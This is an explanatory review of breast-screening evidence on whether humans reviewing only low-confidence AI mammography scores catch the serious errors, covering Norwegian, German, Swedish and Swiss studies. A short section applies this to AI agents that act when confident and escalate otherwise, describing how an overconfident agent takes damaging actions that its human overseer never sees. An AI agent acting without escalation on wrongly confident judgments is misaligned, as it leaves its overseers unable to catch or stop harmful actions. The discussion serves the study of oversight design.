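# Does reviewing only low-confidence AI outputs catch the errors that matter? Evidence from breast screening and what it implies for AI agents

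## How screening programmes use AI scores, and what counts as a serious miss

In selective review, an AI system settles the cases it is confident about and people review the rest. Breast cancer screening has tried this on a larger scale than any other field. It is also an unusually good test, because cancers that surface later show which confident verdicts were wrong. European programmes generally invite women aged 50 to 69 who have no symptoms for a mammogram (a breast X-ray), most often every two years. Nearly all of these women are healthy, so a system that could safely clear even half of them would save radiologists a great deal of reading. The risk is that people who see only the doubtful cases cannot correct the AI's confident mistakes. AI agents that ask for help only when unsure carry the same risk.

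### One mammogram, from reading to follow-up

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk et al., 2025) describes the German procedure. Each woman has four images taken, two of each breast, and two radiologists read them independently, which is called double reading. If either radiologist finds something suspicious, the examination goes to a consensus conference, where the two readers and a head radiologist look at it again. If they still find it suspicious, the programme recalls the woman for further tests such as ultrasound, magnified views or MRI, and some women go on to a biopsy. Of every 1,000 women in the study, about 118 had their examination sent to the conference, 42 came back for tests, 10 had a biopsy and 6 were found to have cancer.

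The conference is one form of arbitration, a further human decision on whether to recall, and the details vary between programmes. In Norway, each radiologist scores each breast from 1 (negative) to 5 (high suspicion), and a score of 2 or more from either radiologist sends the examination to a meeting (Hovda, Larsen and colleagues, 2025, *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system*). In the part of southern Sweden studied in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues), the second reader sees the first reader's assessment, and the readers choose which difficult cases two radiologists should settle together. Arbitration usually ends without a recall, as it did for nearly two thirds of the examinations that reached the conference in the German figures. This spares many healthy women a recall, but a real cancer can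 also be missed at this stage.

Lång and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 people than single reading, a modest gain. The European Commission's *European guidelines on breast cancer screening and diagnosis* (July 2026 version) suggest using double reading and adding AI support to it, but advise against replacing it with a single reader supported by AI. They rate the evidence for both AI recommendations as very low certainty.

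Screening programmes give further tests only to the women they recall, so they cannot tell at the time which of the other women have a missed cancer. Some women with a missed cancer later develop a lump or another symptom. An interval cancer is one diagnosed after a negative screen and before the next scheduled one. The Norwegian definition covers the 24 months after a negative screen, and also months 6 to 24 after a recall that found nothing. The next screening round finds other missed cancers, which are called next-round cancers.

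Programmes find interval cancers by matching their own records against a cancer registry, using a personal identity number or, if that is unavailable, names, birth dates and addresses. *Use of population-based cancer registry data to evaluate organized breast cancer screening* (Kam, Guillaume and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 26 European studies that used this method. Some registries were three years behind, and the studies defined interval cancer differently, so rates are not always comparable between countries.

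An evaluation without this follow-up can leave out the errors at issue. Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022), in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, tested their system only on cancers that screening had found. This suited their aim of comparing the AI with one radiologist, but it meant that double reading automatically had a sensitivity of 100%. The data could not include a cancer that both readers and the AI had overlooked.

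Some interval cancers occur without anyone having made a mistake, because the tumour developed between two screens or could not be seen on the X-ray. Lång and colleagues cite retrospective studies in which about 20–30% of interval cancers showed highly suspicious signs on the earlier mammogram.

### How a score becomes a band of confident normals

Sossavi, Roy and Molière (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, sorted 13 studies by the AI's role. In some, the AI replaced one of the two readers. In others, it marked suspicious areas on the image but did not count as a reader. The rest used it for triage, where the AI's risk score determines how many people, if any, read an examination. In triage, the examinations with the lowest scores form the confident-normal band.

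Much of the evidence comes from two commercial systems. One of them, Transpara, made by the Dutch company ScreenPoint Medical, scores each examination from 1 to 10, and the company sets the scale so that roughly a tenth of examinations receive each score. A score of 7 therefore shows how an examination ranks against others, not a 70% chance of cancer. In MASAI, a Swedish randomised trial, almost all the cancers found at screening were in examinations with high scores. Lång and colleagues report that radiologists found six cancers among the 30,464 examinations with scores of 1 to 7, or 0.2 per 1,000. The rate was 4.7 per 1,000 for scores of 8 and 9, and 72.3 per 1,000 for a score of 10, which only 7% of examinations received. These rates exclude interval cancers, which screening did not find.

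The programme chooses which scores on such a scale count as "confident", and that choice affects how many cancers it finds. *Possible strategies for use of artificial intelligence in screen-reading of mammograms* simulated different cutoffs on 122,969 Norwegian examinations with scores from 1 to 10. Double reading had found cancer in 0.61% of them. If the programme had treated scores 1 to 5 as negative, it would have halved the reading and still found cancer in 0.60%. Treating scores 1 to 9 as negative would have lowered detection to 0.53%.

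Vara, made by a Berlin company of the same name, has score thresholds built into the product. Leibig and colleagues described this approach and called it decision referral. The AI gives each examination a score between 0 and 1. Scores below the lower threshold count as confident normal results, and scores above the upper one count as confident suspicious results. Examinations in between go to a radiologist without an AI verdict. The researchers set the thresholds on one dataset and tested them on another, which included examinations from two screening sites that were new to the model.

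The commercial version uses two separately tuned models. One produces a normal-triage score and is tuned to let as few cancers as possible into the normal group. The other produces a safety-net score and is tuned to raise few false alarms. For the German study, the company set the thresholds so that the system would tag about 60% of examinations as normal and trigger the safety net for about 1.5%, leaving a little under 40% unclassified. The radiologist first reads the examination unaided. A safety-net alert appears only if she calls the examination unsuspicious. It marks the suspect region, and she accepts or rejects it.

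### Risk, doubt and calibration

Routing by estimated risk means choosing examinations by their risk score. Routing by doubt instead uses the chance that the AI's verdict is wrong, whether that verdict is cancer or no cancer. An examination with a 95% chance of cancer is high risk but involves very little doubt, because a verdict of cancer would very likely be right.

RSNA's *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025) describes a system, built by Sarah Verboom and colleagues at Radboud University Medical Center in the Netherlands, that uses the AI's uncertainty to decide which mammograms radiologists read. For each mammogram, the AI estimates the probability of malignancy and how uncertain that probability is. A low probability with little uncertainty counts as normal. A high probability with little uncertainty leads to a recall, with no radiologist involved. Uncertain examinations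 get ordinary double reading. When the researchers ran the system on past Dutch examinations, the AI was certain about 38% of them. Cancer was about as common in the certain group (9.8 per 1,000) as in the uncertain one (8.6 per 1,000), whereas the rate across Transpara's scores climbed from 0.2 to 72.3.

For examinations the AI calls normal, though, ranking by risk is the same as ranking by doubt. Let *p* be the chance that a woman with a given score has cancer. A normal verdict is wrong exactly when she has cancer, so its chance of error is also *p*. (If the AI recalls her, the chance of error is 1 − *p*, which falls as risk rises.) Triage studies, most of which are framed in terms of risk, can therefore serve as evidence about what happens when people skip an AI's high-confidence cases.

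The argument holds only if *p* is the real chance of cancer, which a network's output may not be. A system is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, of the cases it gives a 2% chance of cancer, about 2% should have cancer. Neural networks tend to be overconfident, which is why Verboom's group wanted a separate estimate of uncertainty. Training can distort the numbers further. In *TRUST*, Shafie, Hamilton and colleagues (2026) trained their model on an artificially even mix of cancers and normal images, so they treat its outputs as scores rather than probabilities.

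A badly calibrated score can still rank examinations correctly, and a programme needs only the ranking to draw a band. Measuring how safe the band is requires counting the cancers in it. Shafie and colleagues base their method on that count, using the cancers found among the dismissed cases to compute an upper limit on the true rate at 99% confidence. With *n* dismissed cases and no cancer among them, the limit is 1 − 0.01^(1/*n*), or roughly 4.6/*n*. A thousand dismissed cases without a cancer therefore rule out only rates above 4.6 per 1,000, which is not far below the overall cancer detection rate in German screening. Ruling out rates above 0.2 per 1,000 would take about 23,000 such cases, so a small study cannot show that a confident-normal band is safe, even if it finds no cancer there.

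### Three kinds of failure

A recoverable miss is an AI error that the human review being removed would have corrected. In the Dutch data, the AI rated a 52-year-old woman's mammogram as normal with high confidence, and the first radiologist also judged it normal. The second radiologist saw suspicious calcifications, arbitration upheld that reading, and tests found ductal carcinoma in situ, an early cancer still confined to the milk ducts. Under the hybrid scheme, no person would have looked at the mammogram. Whether a miss is recoverable depends on which review is removed, since the first radiologist alone would not have caught this cancer. In the German study, radiologists using the AI found 20 cancers among the 154,891 examinations it had tagged as normal. Radiologists who hadn't seen the AI's tag might have found more, because of automation bias, the tendency to go along with a machine's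 result even when it is wrong.

With other cancers in the band, the AI gives a low score, both radiologists see nothing, and the diagnosis comes months later. In the Norwegian data of Hovda and colleagues, these interval cancers outnumbered screen-detected ones nearly six to one among the 70% of examinations with the lowest scores. Having two radiologists read these examinations would not have found the cancers, since two had already looked. Skipping human reading is therefore not to blame for them, but any description of how safe a "normal" result is should include them.

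Human review itself fails when the AI correctly flags a cancer but readers dismiss the flag, either individually or at an arbitration meeting. The German radiologists saw safety-net alerts on 2,233 examinations and rejected slightly more than half of them. The alerts they accepted led to 204 cancer diagnoses. Eisemann and colleagues could not yet tell how many of the rejected alerts were correct, and planned to find out from two to three years of follow-up. Written records may not help much, because Schiaffino and colleagues (2025), in recommendations for the European Society of Breast Imaging published in *ESR Essentials*, advise that radiologists may overrule an AI finding without explaining why in the report.

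### Why a severe error counts for more than a frequent one

Overall accuracy is close to useless for judging screening software because the two kinds of error differ so much in the harm they do. Software that labelled every woman healthy would be right more than 99% of the time while missing every cancer. False alarms are more common than missed cancers. About 85 of every 100 women whom the German programme recalled had no cancer. They went through anxiety and extra tests, and some had a biopsy, but for most women without cancer the process ends within about two weeks. A missed cancer can keep growing until it causes symptoms or the next screen, which may be two years away.

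Missed cancers also differ in severity. Pathologists grade a tumour from 1 to 3 by how abnormal its cells look, and grade 3 tumours tend to grow fastest. *Impact of digital breast tomosynthesis on screening performance and interval cancer rates*, a meta-analysis, found that 39.4% of interval cancers were grade 3, compared with 17.7% of screen-detected cancers, and that 43.8% had reached the lymph nodes, compared with 13.4%. *A comparative analysis of risk factor associations*, which followed more than half a million postmenopausal women in England, found that the odds of cancer in the lymph nodes were 2.3 times as high for interval cancers. *Severity and risk factors of interval breast cancer in Queensland, Australia* found that interval cancers had 2.6 times the odds of being triple-negative, meaning they lack the three receptors that several of the main breast cancer drugs target.

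In the studies that Kam and colleagues reviewed, five-year survival was also higher for women with screen-detected cancer (91–94%) than for women whose cancer was found between screens or outside screening (77–84%). Part of that gap arises because earlier diagnosis lengthens measured survival even if it does not postpone death, and because screening is better at catching slow-growing tumours, including a few that would never have caused harm. In some studies the gap shrank or vanished once researchers adjusted for factors such as stage and tumour size. An interval cancer in the confident-normal band is therefore usually more dangerous than a screen-detected one, but a better reading would not necessarily have improved the woman's odds to the same level. Some of these tumours are dangerous because they grow fast, and those may not have been visible when she was screened.

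### The question for AI agents

An AI agent is a program, now usually built on a language model, that carries out tasks by taking actions such as editing files, sending messages or changing records. Many agents are designed to proceed when they are confident and otherwise to escalate, which means handing the decision to a person or a stronger model. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) points out that whenever an agent acts, it also implicitly decides not to ask, and that an overconfident model will act too often even under a rule that correctly weighs the burden of asking against the harm of a mistake. A wrong action taken with high confidence is the counterpart of a cancer in the confident-normal band, because the person who answers the agent's questions never hears of it. The important questions are therefore how many of an agent's most damaging actions it takes without asking, and whether a person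 who had seen them beforehand would have stopped them.

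## A million Norwegian examinations: which cancers the AI was sure were absent

Hovda and colleagues had enough mammograms to count the few cancers in a confident-normal band. They used 1,017,208 examinations from 2004 to 2021 at ten centres in Norway's national programme, BreastScreen Norway. Two radiologists had originally read each examination without AI, and the programme's records showed which women were diagnosed with cancer. Radiologists had found 5,977 cancers at screening, and another 1,812 were interval cancers. The researchers ran the images through Vara and looked at the scores of the women with cancer.

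The researchers ranked all the examinations by Vara's normal-triage score and set the band at the lowest 50, 70, 80 or 90% of scores. In each case they assumed that no radiologist would look at the examinations in the band.

### Right 999 times in 1,000

| Examinations treated as normal | Screen-detected cancers in the band | Interval cancers in the band | Share of all cancers | Cancers per 1,000 examinations in the band |
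|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest 50% | 21 | 342 | 4.7% | 0.7 |
| Lowest 70% | 107 | 625 | 9.4% | 1.0 |
| Lowest 80% | 200 | 838 | 13.3% | 1.3 |
| Lowest 90% | 423 | 1,116 | 19.8% | 1.7 |

In the 70% band, about 712,000 examinations, a normal verdict was right about 999 times in 1,000, compared with 992 for calling every woman in the study healthy. The band contained 732 of the 7,789 cancers, or 9.4%. Widening it to 90% of examinations lowers the accuracy only slightly, to 998 in 1,000, but more than doubles the share of cancers it contains.

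When two Norwegian radiologists clear a woman, her chance of an interval cancer is about 1.8 in 1,000. Before anyone has read her mammogram, a woman in the 70% band has a lower chance, about 1.0 in 1,000, of any cancer being found at this screen or before the next. By this standard the band is safer than the programme's existing all-clear, which is a fair argument for the AI, but the comparison is between different groups of women. For women in the band, double reading lowers the rate of undetected cancer from 1.03 to 0.88 per 1,000, and the programme would lose that benefit if it stopped reading their mammograms.

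The difference between those two rates comes from the 107 screen-detected cancers, 1.8% of all cancers found at screening. These are the recoverable misses, because radiologists found them in the review that the band would remove. Neither the AI nor the two radiologists who read each examination detected the other 625 cancers, which were 34.5% of all interval cancers.

The score ranked the cancers radiologists had found much better than the interval cancers they had not. An uninformative score would have placed 70% of each group in the band. A common measure of ranking is the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen examination with cancer scores higher than a randomly chosen one without. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Vara reached 0.974 for screen-detected cancers and 0.921 for all cancers together, which implies roughly 0.75 for interval cancers alone.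 No system could close that gap completely, because some interval cancers form after the examination.

### What it takes to recover one cancer

Averages over a whole band hide how unevenly the cancers lie within it. Subtracting each band from the next gives separate slices of the ranking:

| Slice of the ranking | Examinations | Screen-detected cancers | Interval cancers | All cancers per 1,000 | Examinations per screen-detected cancer |
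|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest 50% | 509,000 | 21 | 342 | 0.7 | 24,200 |
| 50% to 70% | 203,000 | 86 | 283 | 1.8 | 2,400 |
| 70% to 80% | 102,000 | 93 | 213 | 3.0 | 1,100 |
| 80% to 90% | 102,000 | 223 | 278 | 4.9 | 460 |
| Highest 10% | 102,000 | 5,554 | 696 | 61.4 | 18 |

The rate of screen-detected cancer is more than a thousand times as high in the highest tenth as in the lowest half, while the rate of interval cancer is about ten times as high.

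Radiologists would have to read about 6,700 examinations across the whole 70% band to find one cancer, or about 13,300 separate readings under double reading. This average is a poor guide to where the band should end. A programme that already leaves the lowest half unread and is considering 70% should look at the examinations between those two points, where radiologists found one cancer in every 2,400. Extending the band from 70% to 80% would miss one cancer for every 1,100 additional examinations left unread.

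A single radiologist might find most of these cancers with half the readings. *Possible strategies for use of artificial intelligence in screen-reading of mammograms* simulated single reading of the roughly 86,000 examinations with Transpara scores of 1 to 7. Double reading had found 33 cancers in this group. The first reader alone would have found 27 of them, or one per 3,200 readings. The second reader added the other six, or one per 14,300 readings. The simulation reused the first radiologist's original decisions, but radiologists might read differently if they knew that the AI had cleared a case and that no colleague would check it.

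Reading the examinations scored 1 to 7 also produces false alarms. In the same simulation, leaving them unread cut recalls from 3,896 to 2,564. Only 33 of the 1,332 women no longer recalled had cancer, so radiologists had called back about 39 healthy women for each cancer they found in this band, compared with about four across the whole sample. *Performance of an Artificial Intelligence System for Breast Cancer Detection* (2024) reports a similar pattern for a different system, tested on 661,695 Norwegian examinations. The half with the lowest scores contained 26 of the 3,807 screen-detected cancers and 2,725 of the 16,040 false alarms, or about 105 false alarms per cancer. Part of the case for leaving a confident-normal band unread is therefore that it would spare healthy women further tests, apart from any saving in radiologists' time.

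### The 107 cancers that radiologists had found

Hovda and colleagues expressed the loss as a fall in sensitivity from 76.7% to 75.3%, counting every interval cancer as a miss. Double reading found 5,977 of the 7,789 cancers. If no one had read the examinations in the 70% band, screening would have found 107 fewer, or 5,870, which is closer to 75.4%. Across the whole programme, that is one extra missed cancer for about every 9,500 examinations.

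In 40 of these 107 cancers, one radiologist had originally given a 1 on the five-point Norwegian scale and the other only a 2, "probably benign". These cancers were found because one reader had a slight doubt and a consensus meeting followed. In another 12, both radiologists had given a 3 or higher, and Hovda and colleagues concede that the AI should probably have scored these higher. Twelve such errors in 712,000 examinations is a very low rate, but they are the clearest examples in the data of confident AI mistakes that an ordinary reading would have corrected.

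The low-scored cancers also tended to look different on the X-ray from the high-scored ones. Among the invasive low-scored cancers with a recorded appearance, 35% showed up as an asymmetry between the breasts and 22% as a spiculated mass, a lump with spikes radiating from it. Spiculated masses made up 47% of the cancers with the most suspicious 3% of scores. Asymmetries and smooth masses are often harmless, and radiologists judge them partly by comparing the image with the woman's earlier mammograms. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) discusses the one Norwegian test of giving the AI earlier images too. It covered 30,724 examinations by tomosynthesis, a form of mammography that builds up a layered image, and the earlier images made no significant difference to the AI's AUC.

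Vara's second model, the safety net, would not have caught any of the 107 cancers, since none ranked even in the top 10% of examinations by safety-net score. With the band at 90%, the safety net would have caught 15 of the 423 screen-detected cancers inside the band. The two models nearly always missed the same cancers, so a second check by the same system offers little protection against its confident errors.

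The safety net could help with cancers outside the band. The 3% of examinations with the highest safety-net scores included 344 that preceded an interval cancer, and both radiologists had scored 226 of those as negative. If alerts had led radiologists to find just under a third of the 344, the gain would have offset the 107 losses. It is uncertain whether they would have, because the researchers did not check that the AI had marked the right spot, and an alert only helps if people act on it. Even if the numbers balanced, women whose cancers radiologists would have found without AI would be worse off.

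### Severity at the two ends of the scale

An AI's confident errors would matter less if the cancers it missed were mostly slow-growing. The table below compares invasive cancers in the 70% band with those in the most suspicious 3% of examinations and those in between, which Vara leaves unclassified. Percentages exclude tumours for which the relevant information was not recorded.

| Invasive cancers | Median diameter | Grade 3 | Spread to lymph nodes | Triple-negative |
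|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screen-detected, 70% band | 10 mm | 16.9% | 18.4% | 9.2% |
| Screen-detected, unclassified | 10 mm | 19.9% | 12.1% | 8.7% |
| Screen-detected, most suspicious 3% | 13 mm | 20.4% | 21.4% | 5.1% |
| Interval, 70% band | 16 mm | 38.9% | 30.9% | 18.8% |
| Interval, unclassified | 18 mm | 39.6% | 35.3% | 13.1% |
| Interval, most suspicious 3% | 17 mm | 25.4% | 34.5% | 7.3% |

Screen-detected cancers in the band were on the whole slightly milder than those with the most suspicious scores. They were smaller and a little less often grade 3. Their higher share of triple-negative tumours suggests the opposite, but it is based on only seven cases.

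Interval cancers show the opposite pattern. Triple-negative tumours made up 18.8% of interval cancers in the confident-normal band and 7.3% of those in the most suspicious 3%. Grade 3 tumours were also much more common in the confident-normal band. Hovda and colleagues ran no significance tests on these figures, but each difference is about four standard errors, far more than chance would be likely to produce. Tumour size and lymph node spread differed less. The diameters are also the least reliable figures in the table because they exclude women who had drug treatment before surgery. Doctors often choose that treatment for larger or more aggressive tumours, and it was given for about 27% of the invasive interval cancers.

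This is probably because the score reflects how visible a tumour was on the day of the X-ray. Cancers that radiologists found despite a low score were faint and usually still small. An interval cancer with a low score probably left little or no trace on the image, then grew enough to be diagnosed within two years, as aggressive tumours do. An interval cancer with a high score was more likely to have been visible already, and a tumour that was visible at screening but took months to be diagnosed was probably growing more slowly. Hovda and colleagues also interpret the pattern as a sign that cancers missed by both radiologists and AI grow fast.

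Other Norwegian data point in the same direction, though less firmly. *Artificial Intelligence Evaluation of 122 969 Mammography Examinations* (2022), which used Transpara, found the same reversal between screen-detected and interval cancers. In *AI performance by mammographic density in a retrospective cohort study* (Bergan, Larsen and colleagues, 2024), 45.9% of invasive interval cancers with scores below 10 were grade 3, compared with 32.4% of those with a score of 10. With fewer than 200 interval cancers in the study, that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.17).

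A low score therefore doesn't mean that a missed tumour will be mild. The 70% band contained 10% of the invasive cancers with a recorded subtype, but 23% of the triple-negative ones (105 of 459). Human review would have caught few of these triple-negative cancers, since radiologists found only seven of the 105 at screening. Still, the recoverable misses included some dangerous tumours. Fifteen were grade 3, or about one for every 47,000 examinations in the band, and 16 had spread to the lymph nodes.

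It is less clear how much these differences matter for survival. Niraula, Biswanger and colleagues (2020), in *Incidence, Characteristics, and Outcomes of Interval Breast Cancers*, followed 69,025 women in a Canadian screening programme and found that interval cancers carried 3.5 times the hazard of death from breast cancer that screen-detected cancers did. The question here, however, is whether interval cancers that showed no sign at screening are deadlier than those that did. *Survival among women diagnosed with screen-detected or interval breast cancer* examined this in Norway. Cancers with no visible sign on the earlier mammogram had worse tumour features, but survival three years after diagnosis did not differ once the researchers had adjusted for age, tumour size, grade and subtype. Three years is a short follow-up for breast cancer, and adjusting for grade and subtype removes much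 of the disadvantage the comparison is meant to measure.

### Other samples and a newer version of the software

Koch, Larsen and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway*, had studied a similar question about Transpara with a much smaller sample. They took the cancers diagnosed at Stavanger University Hospital between 2010 and 2018 and matched each with ten randomly chosen negative examinations from women of similar age. This kind of sample, called cancer-enriched, provides plenty of cancers without requiring a million mammograms. It can show what share of the cancers received low scores, but not how common cancer is in a score band, because cancer is far more common in the sample than in real screening.

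Examinations scored 1 to 5 included 15 of the 949 screen-detected cancers (1.6%) and 74 of the 305 interval cancers (24.3%). They made up 58% of the cancer-free examinations, roughly the share they would cover in ordinary screening. In the larger study, Vara's 50% band included 18.9% of interval cancers and its 70% band included 34.5%. The 24.3% here is about what one would expect from a band covering 58% of examinations, even though the two products come from different companies and were tested on samples of very different design.

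Bergan and colleagues used 99,489 ordinary screening examinations from Stavanger and Bergen rather than a sample enriched with cancers. Transpara gave its lowest possible score, 1, to three of the 688 screen-detected cancers and 13 of the 195 interval cancers, so even that score did not rule out cancer.

A natural hope is that better software will shrink the problem. Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, tested this by running the same 117,709 examinations through two versions of Transpara, 1.7 and 2.1. The newer version became available for clinical use in December 2024. Scores 1 to 7, which the company labels low risk, make up a band close in size to Vara's 70%, so the results can stand side by side:

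| Study and system | Share of examinations in the band | Screen-detected cancers in the band | Interval cancers in the band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hovda and colleagues, Vara 2.8 | 70% | 107 of 5,977 (1.8%) | 625 of 1,812 (34.5%) |
| Koch and colleagues, Transpara 1.7 | 73% of cancer-free examinations | 26 of 949 (2.7%) | 109 of 305 (35.7%) |
| Bergan and colleagues, Transpara 1.7 | 71% | 21 of 688 (3.1%) | 64 of 195 (32.8%) |
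| Larsen and colleagues, Transpara 1.7 | 68% | 32 of 737 (4.3%) | 61 of 200 (30.5%) |
| Larsen and colleagues, Transpara 2.1 | 68% | 10 of 737 (1.4%) | 67 of 200 (33.5%) |

The update cut recoverable misses from 32 to 10, while interval cancers in the band rose from 61 to 67. A programme using the newer version would lose far fewer cancers by leaving the band unread, but a "normal" result would be only a little more reliable, because most of the cancers in the band are interval cancers. The usual headline measure, the share of normal verdicts that were right, does not show the improvement because it rounds to 99.9% for both versions.

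In all five rows, about a third of interval cancers fall in the band, while the share of screen-detected cancers in it varies threefold. All the samples come from one national programme and probably include many of the same women, so the rows are not five independent confirmations. Larsen and colleagues suggest there may be a limit to what any AI can detect on these images.

An update can also make individual scores worse. Eleven screen-detected cancers that scored 10 under the old version scored below 10 under the new one, and in three of those cases both radiologists had been at least moderately suspicious. Six of the ten invasive tumours among the eleven were grade 3. These cancers did not necessarily fall into the low-risk band, but the lower scores mean a programme cannot assume its old record of confident errors still applies after an upgrade.

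Human readers may add most in women with fatty breasts, although a programme might expect the opposite because dense tissue hides tumours from radiologists. In the enriched sample, double reading found 93.5% of cancers in the fattiest breasts and 62.8% in the densest. With only a Transpara score of 10 counted as positive, the AI flagged 79.3% and 80.9% respectively. On those figures, a programme that left everything below 10 unread would lose most in the fattiest breasts, where radiologists are strongest. Bergan and colleagues found a similar tendency among screen-detected cancers, with 84.0% scoring 10 in the fattiest breasts and 94.7% in the densest, but the numbers were too small to be sure of the difference.

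### Limits of a count made afterwards

These results depend on readings made before AI was in use. The 75.3% estimate assumes that radiologists would read the same way if they saw only the remaining 30% of examinations. Cancer would be about three times as common in that group as in screening overall. Knowing this might make radiologists more alert or quicker to recall women, and having less to read might give them more time for each case.

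Not all the interval cancers in the band are misses. A small review, *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, found nothing on the earlier images for 12 of the 19 interval cancers with scores of 1 to 7. The figure of 9.4% of all cancers therefore overstates the share the AI could have found.

In another respect the count is too low, because it leaves out cancers found at the next screening round. Koch and colleagues had the previous mammograms of 745 women with screen-detected cancer, and the AI had scored 268 of those mammograms (36%) between 1 and 7. Many of these tumours would have been invisible or absent at the time, but nobody re-read the mammograms to check, so it is unknown how many the AI missed.

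Hovda and colleagues also set their band by ranking all the examinations and then taking exactly 70% of them. A live programme can't do this because it needs a threshold fixed in advance, as in the German use of Vara, and the size and safety of the resulting band may vary from place to place. Vara's AUC for all cancers was 0.927 on images from Siemens machines and 0.895 on images from GE machines. With Transpara, 94.8% of screen-detected cancers scored 10 in Stavanger but only 85.6% in Bergen. Hovda and colleagues also left out women recalled because of symptoms and examinations with more or fewer than four images, which Vara could not process.

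At least one radiologist reads every mammogram in both parts of *AIMS Norway*, the Norwegian Institute of Public Health's randomised trial of Transpara, so Norway has not taken these results as grounds for leaving low-risk examinations unread. The first part began recruiting in November 2024 and aims for about 140,000 women. In its AI group, one radiologist reads the low-risk examinations and two read the rest. Radiologists see the AI's result only at the consensus meeting, if a reader has found something suspicious, so it can influence the person reading a low-risk mammogram only through the absence of a second reader. The second part, planned for about 40,000 women, will extend single reading to medium-risk examinations and show radiologists the AI's result from the start.

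## Whether another look would have found those cancers

Reading the confident-normal band would help a woman with an interval cancer only if a person could have seen her tumour on the screening mammogram. An AI score doesn't show whether someone could have, so radiologists re-examine the old images. Most reviews sort interval cancers into three groups. In a true negative, the mammogram shows nothing suspicious where the tumour later appeared. In a cancer with minimal signs, it shows something faint or ambiguous there. In a false negative, it shows an obvious abnormality that should have led to a recall. Some reviews divide minimal signs into "significant" ones, which might have justified a recall, and "non-specific" ones, which probably would not have.

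*Radiological review of prior screening mammograms of screen-detected breast cancer* describes two ways that screening can miss a visible cancer. In misperception, the radiologist does not notice the lesion. In misinterpretation, she notices it, but she or the consensus meeting judges it harmless. An extra reader is an obvious remedy for misperception, but no number of extra readers will correct a misinterpretation if the meeting dismisses what they find.

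### The effect of knowing the outcome

A reviewer who knows that a woman developed cancer, and where, has good reason to suspect a faint patch at that spot. In ordinary screening, the same patch is one of many, nearly all harmless. Godden, Russell and colleagues (2018), in *Screening mammographic interval cancer review*, compared radiologists' decisions at a British screening service with the same radiologists' opinions at a later review of interval cancers. In 53 of 85 instances, a radiologist who had cleared the mammogram at screening would now have recalled the woman. The readers and images were the same, and the main difference was what the readers knew. The sample included only cancers classed at the review as visible, at least with hindsight, so the figure does not apply to interval cancers in general.

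*The epidemiology, radiology and biological characteristics of interval breast cancers* describes a pilot study in which reviewers who knew they were looking at interval cancers called more of them suspicious than reviewers who came across the same mammograms during routine reading. The share of interval cancers classed as false negatives depends heavily on the review method, and ranged from 4% to 40% in a systematic review cited in *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*.

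Researchers can reduce the bias by mixing in normal mammograms, or by showing reviewers the screening images before the diagnostic ones. But if reviewers don't know where the tumour is, they may mark a harmless spot elsewhere in the breast, and the cancer then counts as visible when it was not.

### Interval cancers with low scores

*Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), a Swiss study, used the blinded design. Three radiologists read the screening mammograms of women with interval cancer, mixed with 90 normal ones. If any of the three saw something suspicious, they all discussed the case. If they then agreed on further tests, the researchers classed the cancer as potentially missed. Of the 119 cancers that the AI, iCAD's ProFound AI, could process, 37 (31%) were classed as potentially missed.

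The AI scores each mammogram from 0 to 100. The potentially missed cancers averaged 54 and the others 23.

| AI score | Nothing visible on review | Potentially missed | Potentially missed, share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 10 | 37 | 2 | 5% |
| 10 to 49 | 34 | 16 | 32% |
| 50 or more | 11 | 19 | 63% |

About 87% of women without cancer score below 50, so that range roughly corresponds to a very wide confident-normal band. Of the 89 interval cancers with scores below 50, 18 (20%) were potentially missed.

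The programme's radiologists had discussed both of the potentially missed cancers with scores below 10 at a consensus meeting, and had sent one of the women for further tests, which found no cancer. Of all 37 potentially missed cancers, 23 had gone to consensus and 15 had led to further tests. For many of these women, the failure came after a radiologist had already become suspicious, so more reading alone would not have helped. Subelack and colleagues did not have the images taken at diagnosis, so they could not check whether the abnormality their panel saw was the later cancer.

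In *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?* (2021), Lång, Hofvind and colleagues used Transpara 1.5, an older version, to score 429 interval cancers from southern Sweden. Two radiologists looked at the screening images before the diagnostic ones, but they knew that every woman had developed cancer. They classed 260 cancers as true negatives (median AI score 6.7), 113 as showing minimal signs (9.0) and 56 as false negatives (9.7).

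The spread of those scores gives a rough limit on how many of the interval cancers scored 1 to 7 were visible on the screening mammograms. More than half of the true negatives, at least 130 cancers, scored in that band. Fewer than a quarter of the false negatives did, which is at most 14, along with at most 28 of the cancers with minimal signs. False negatives therefore made up no more than about a tenth of the interval cancers in the band, and visible cancers of any kind no more than about a quarter. Across the whole sample, 35 women had died of their cancer or had cancer that had spread to distant organs. The reviewers saw nothing on the screening mammograms of 20 of these women, even with hindsight.

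The Norwegian tomosynthesis review of 46 interval cancers used a newer version, Transpara 2.1. Its reviewers also had far more help, because they could see the diagnostic images, the pathology reports and the exact site of each tumour, though not the AI's results. Of the 19 cancers with scores of 1 to 7, they classed 12 as true negatives, one as an obvious abnormality, three as significant minimal signs and three as non-specific minimal signs. Across all 46 cancers, 19 were true negatives, and 17 of those were diagnosed more than a year after the screen, which is consistent with tumours that grew in the meantime.

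American data suggest that AI rarely gives a low score when a cancer is visible. *Mammographic classification of interval breast cancers and artificial intelligence performance* (2025) found that AI gave scores of 8 or more to 90% of the mammograms with a reading error and 89% of those with minimal signs that radiologists could have acted on. About one in ten of these mammograms therefore scored 1 to 7. The study covered only cancers diagnosed within 12 months of a screen, which left less time for new tumours to grow. Only 30% of its interval cancers were types that are invisible at screening, compared with 61% in the Swedish review, so its overall visibility figures do not apply to programmes that screen every two years.

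### Cancers that radiologists found despite a low score

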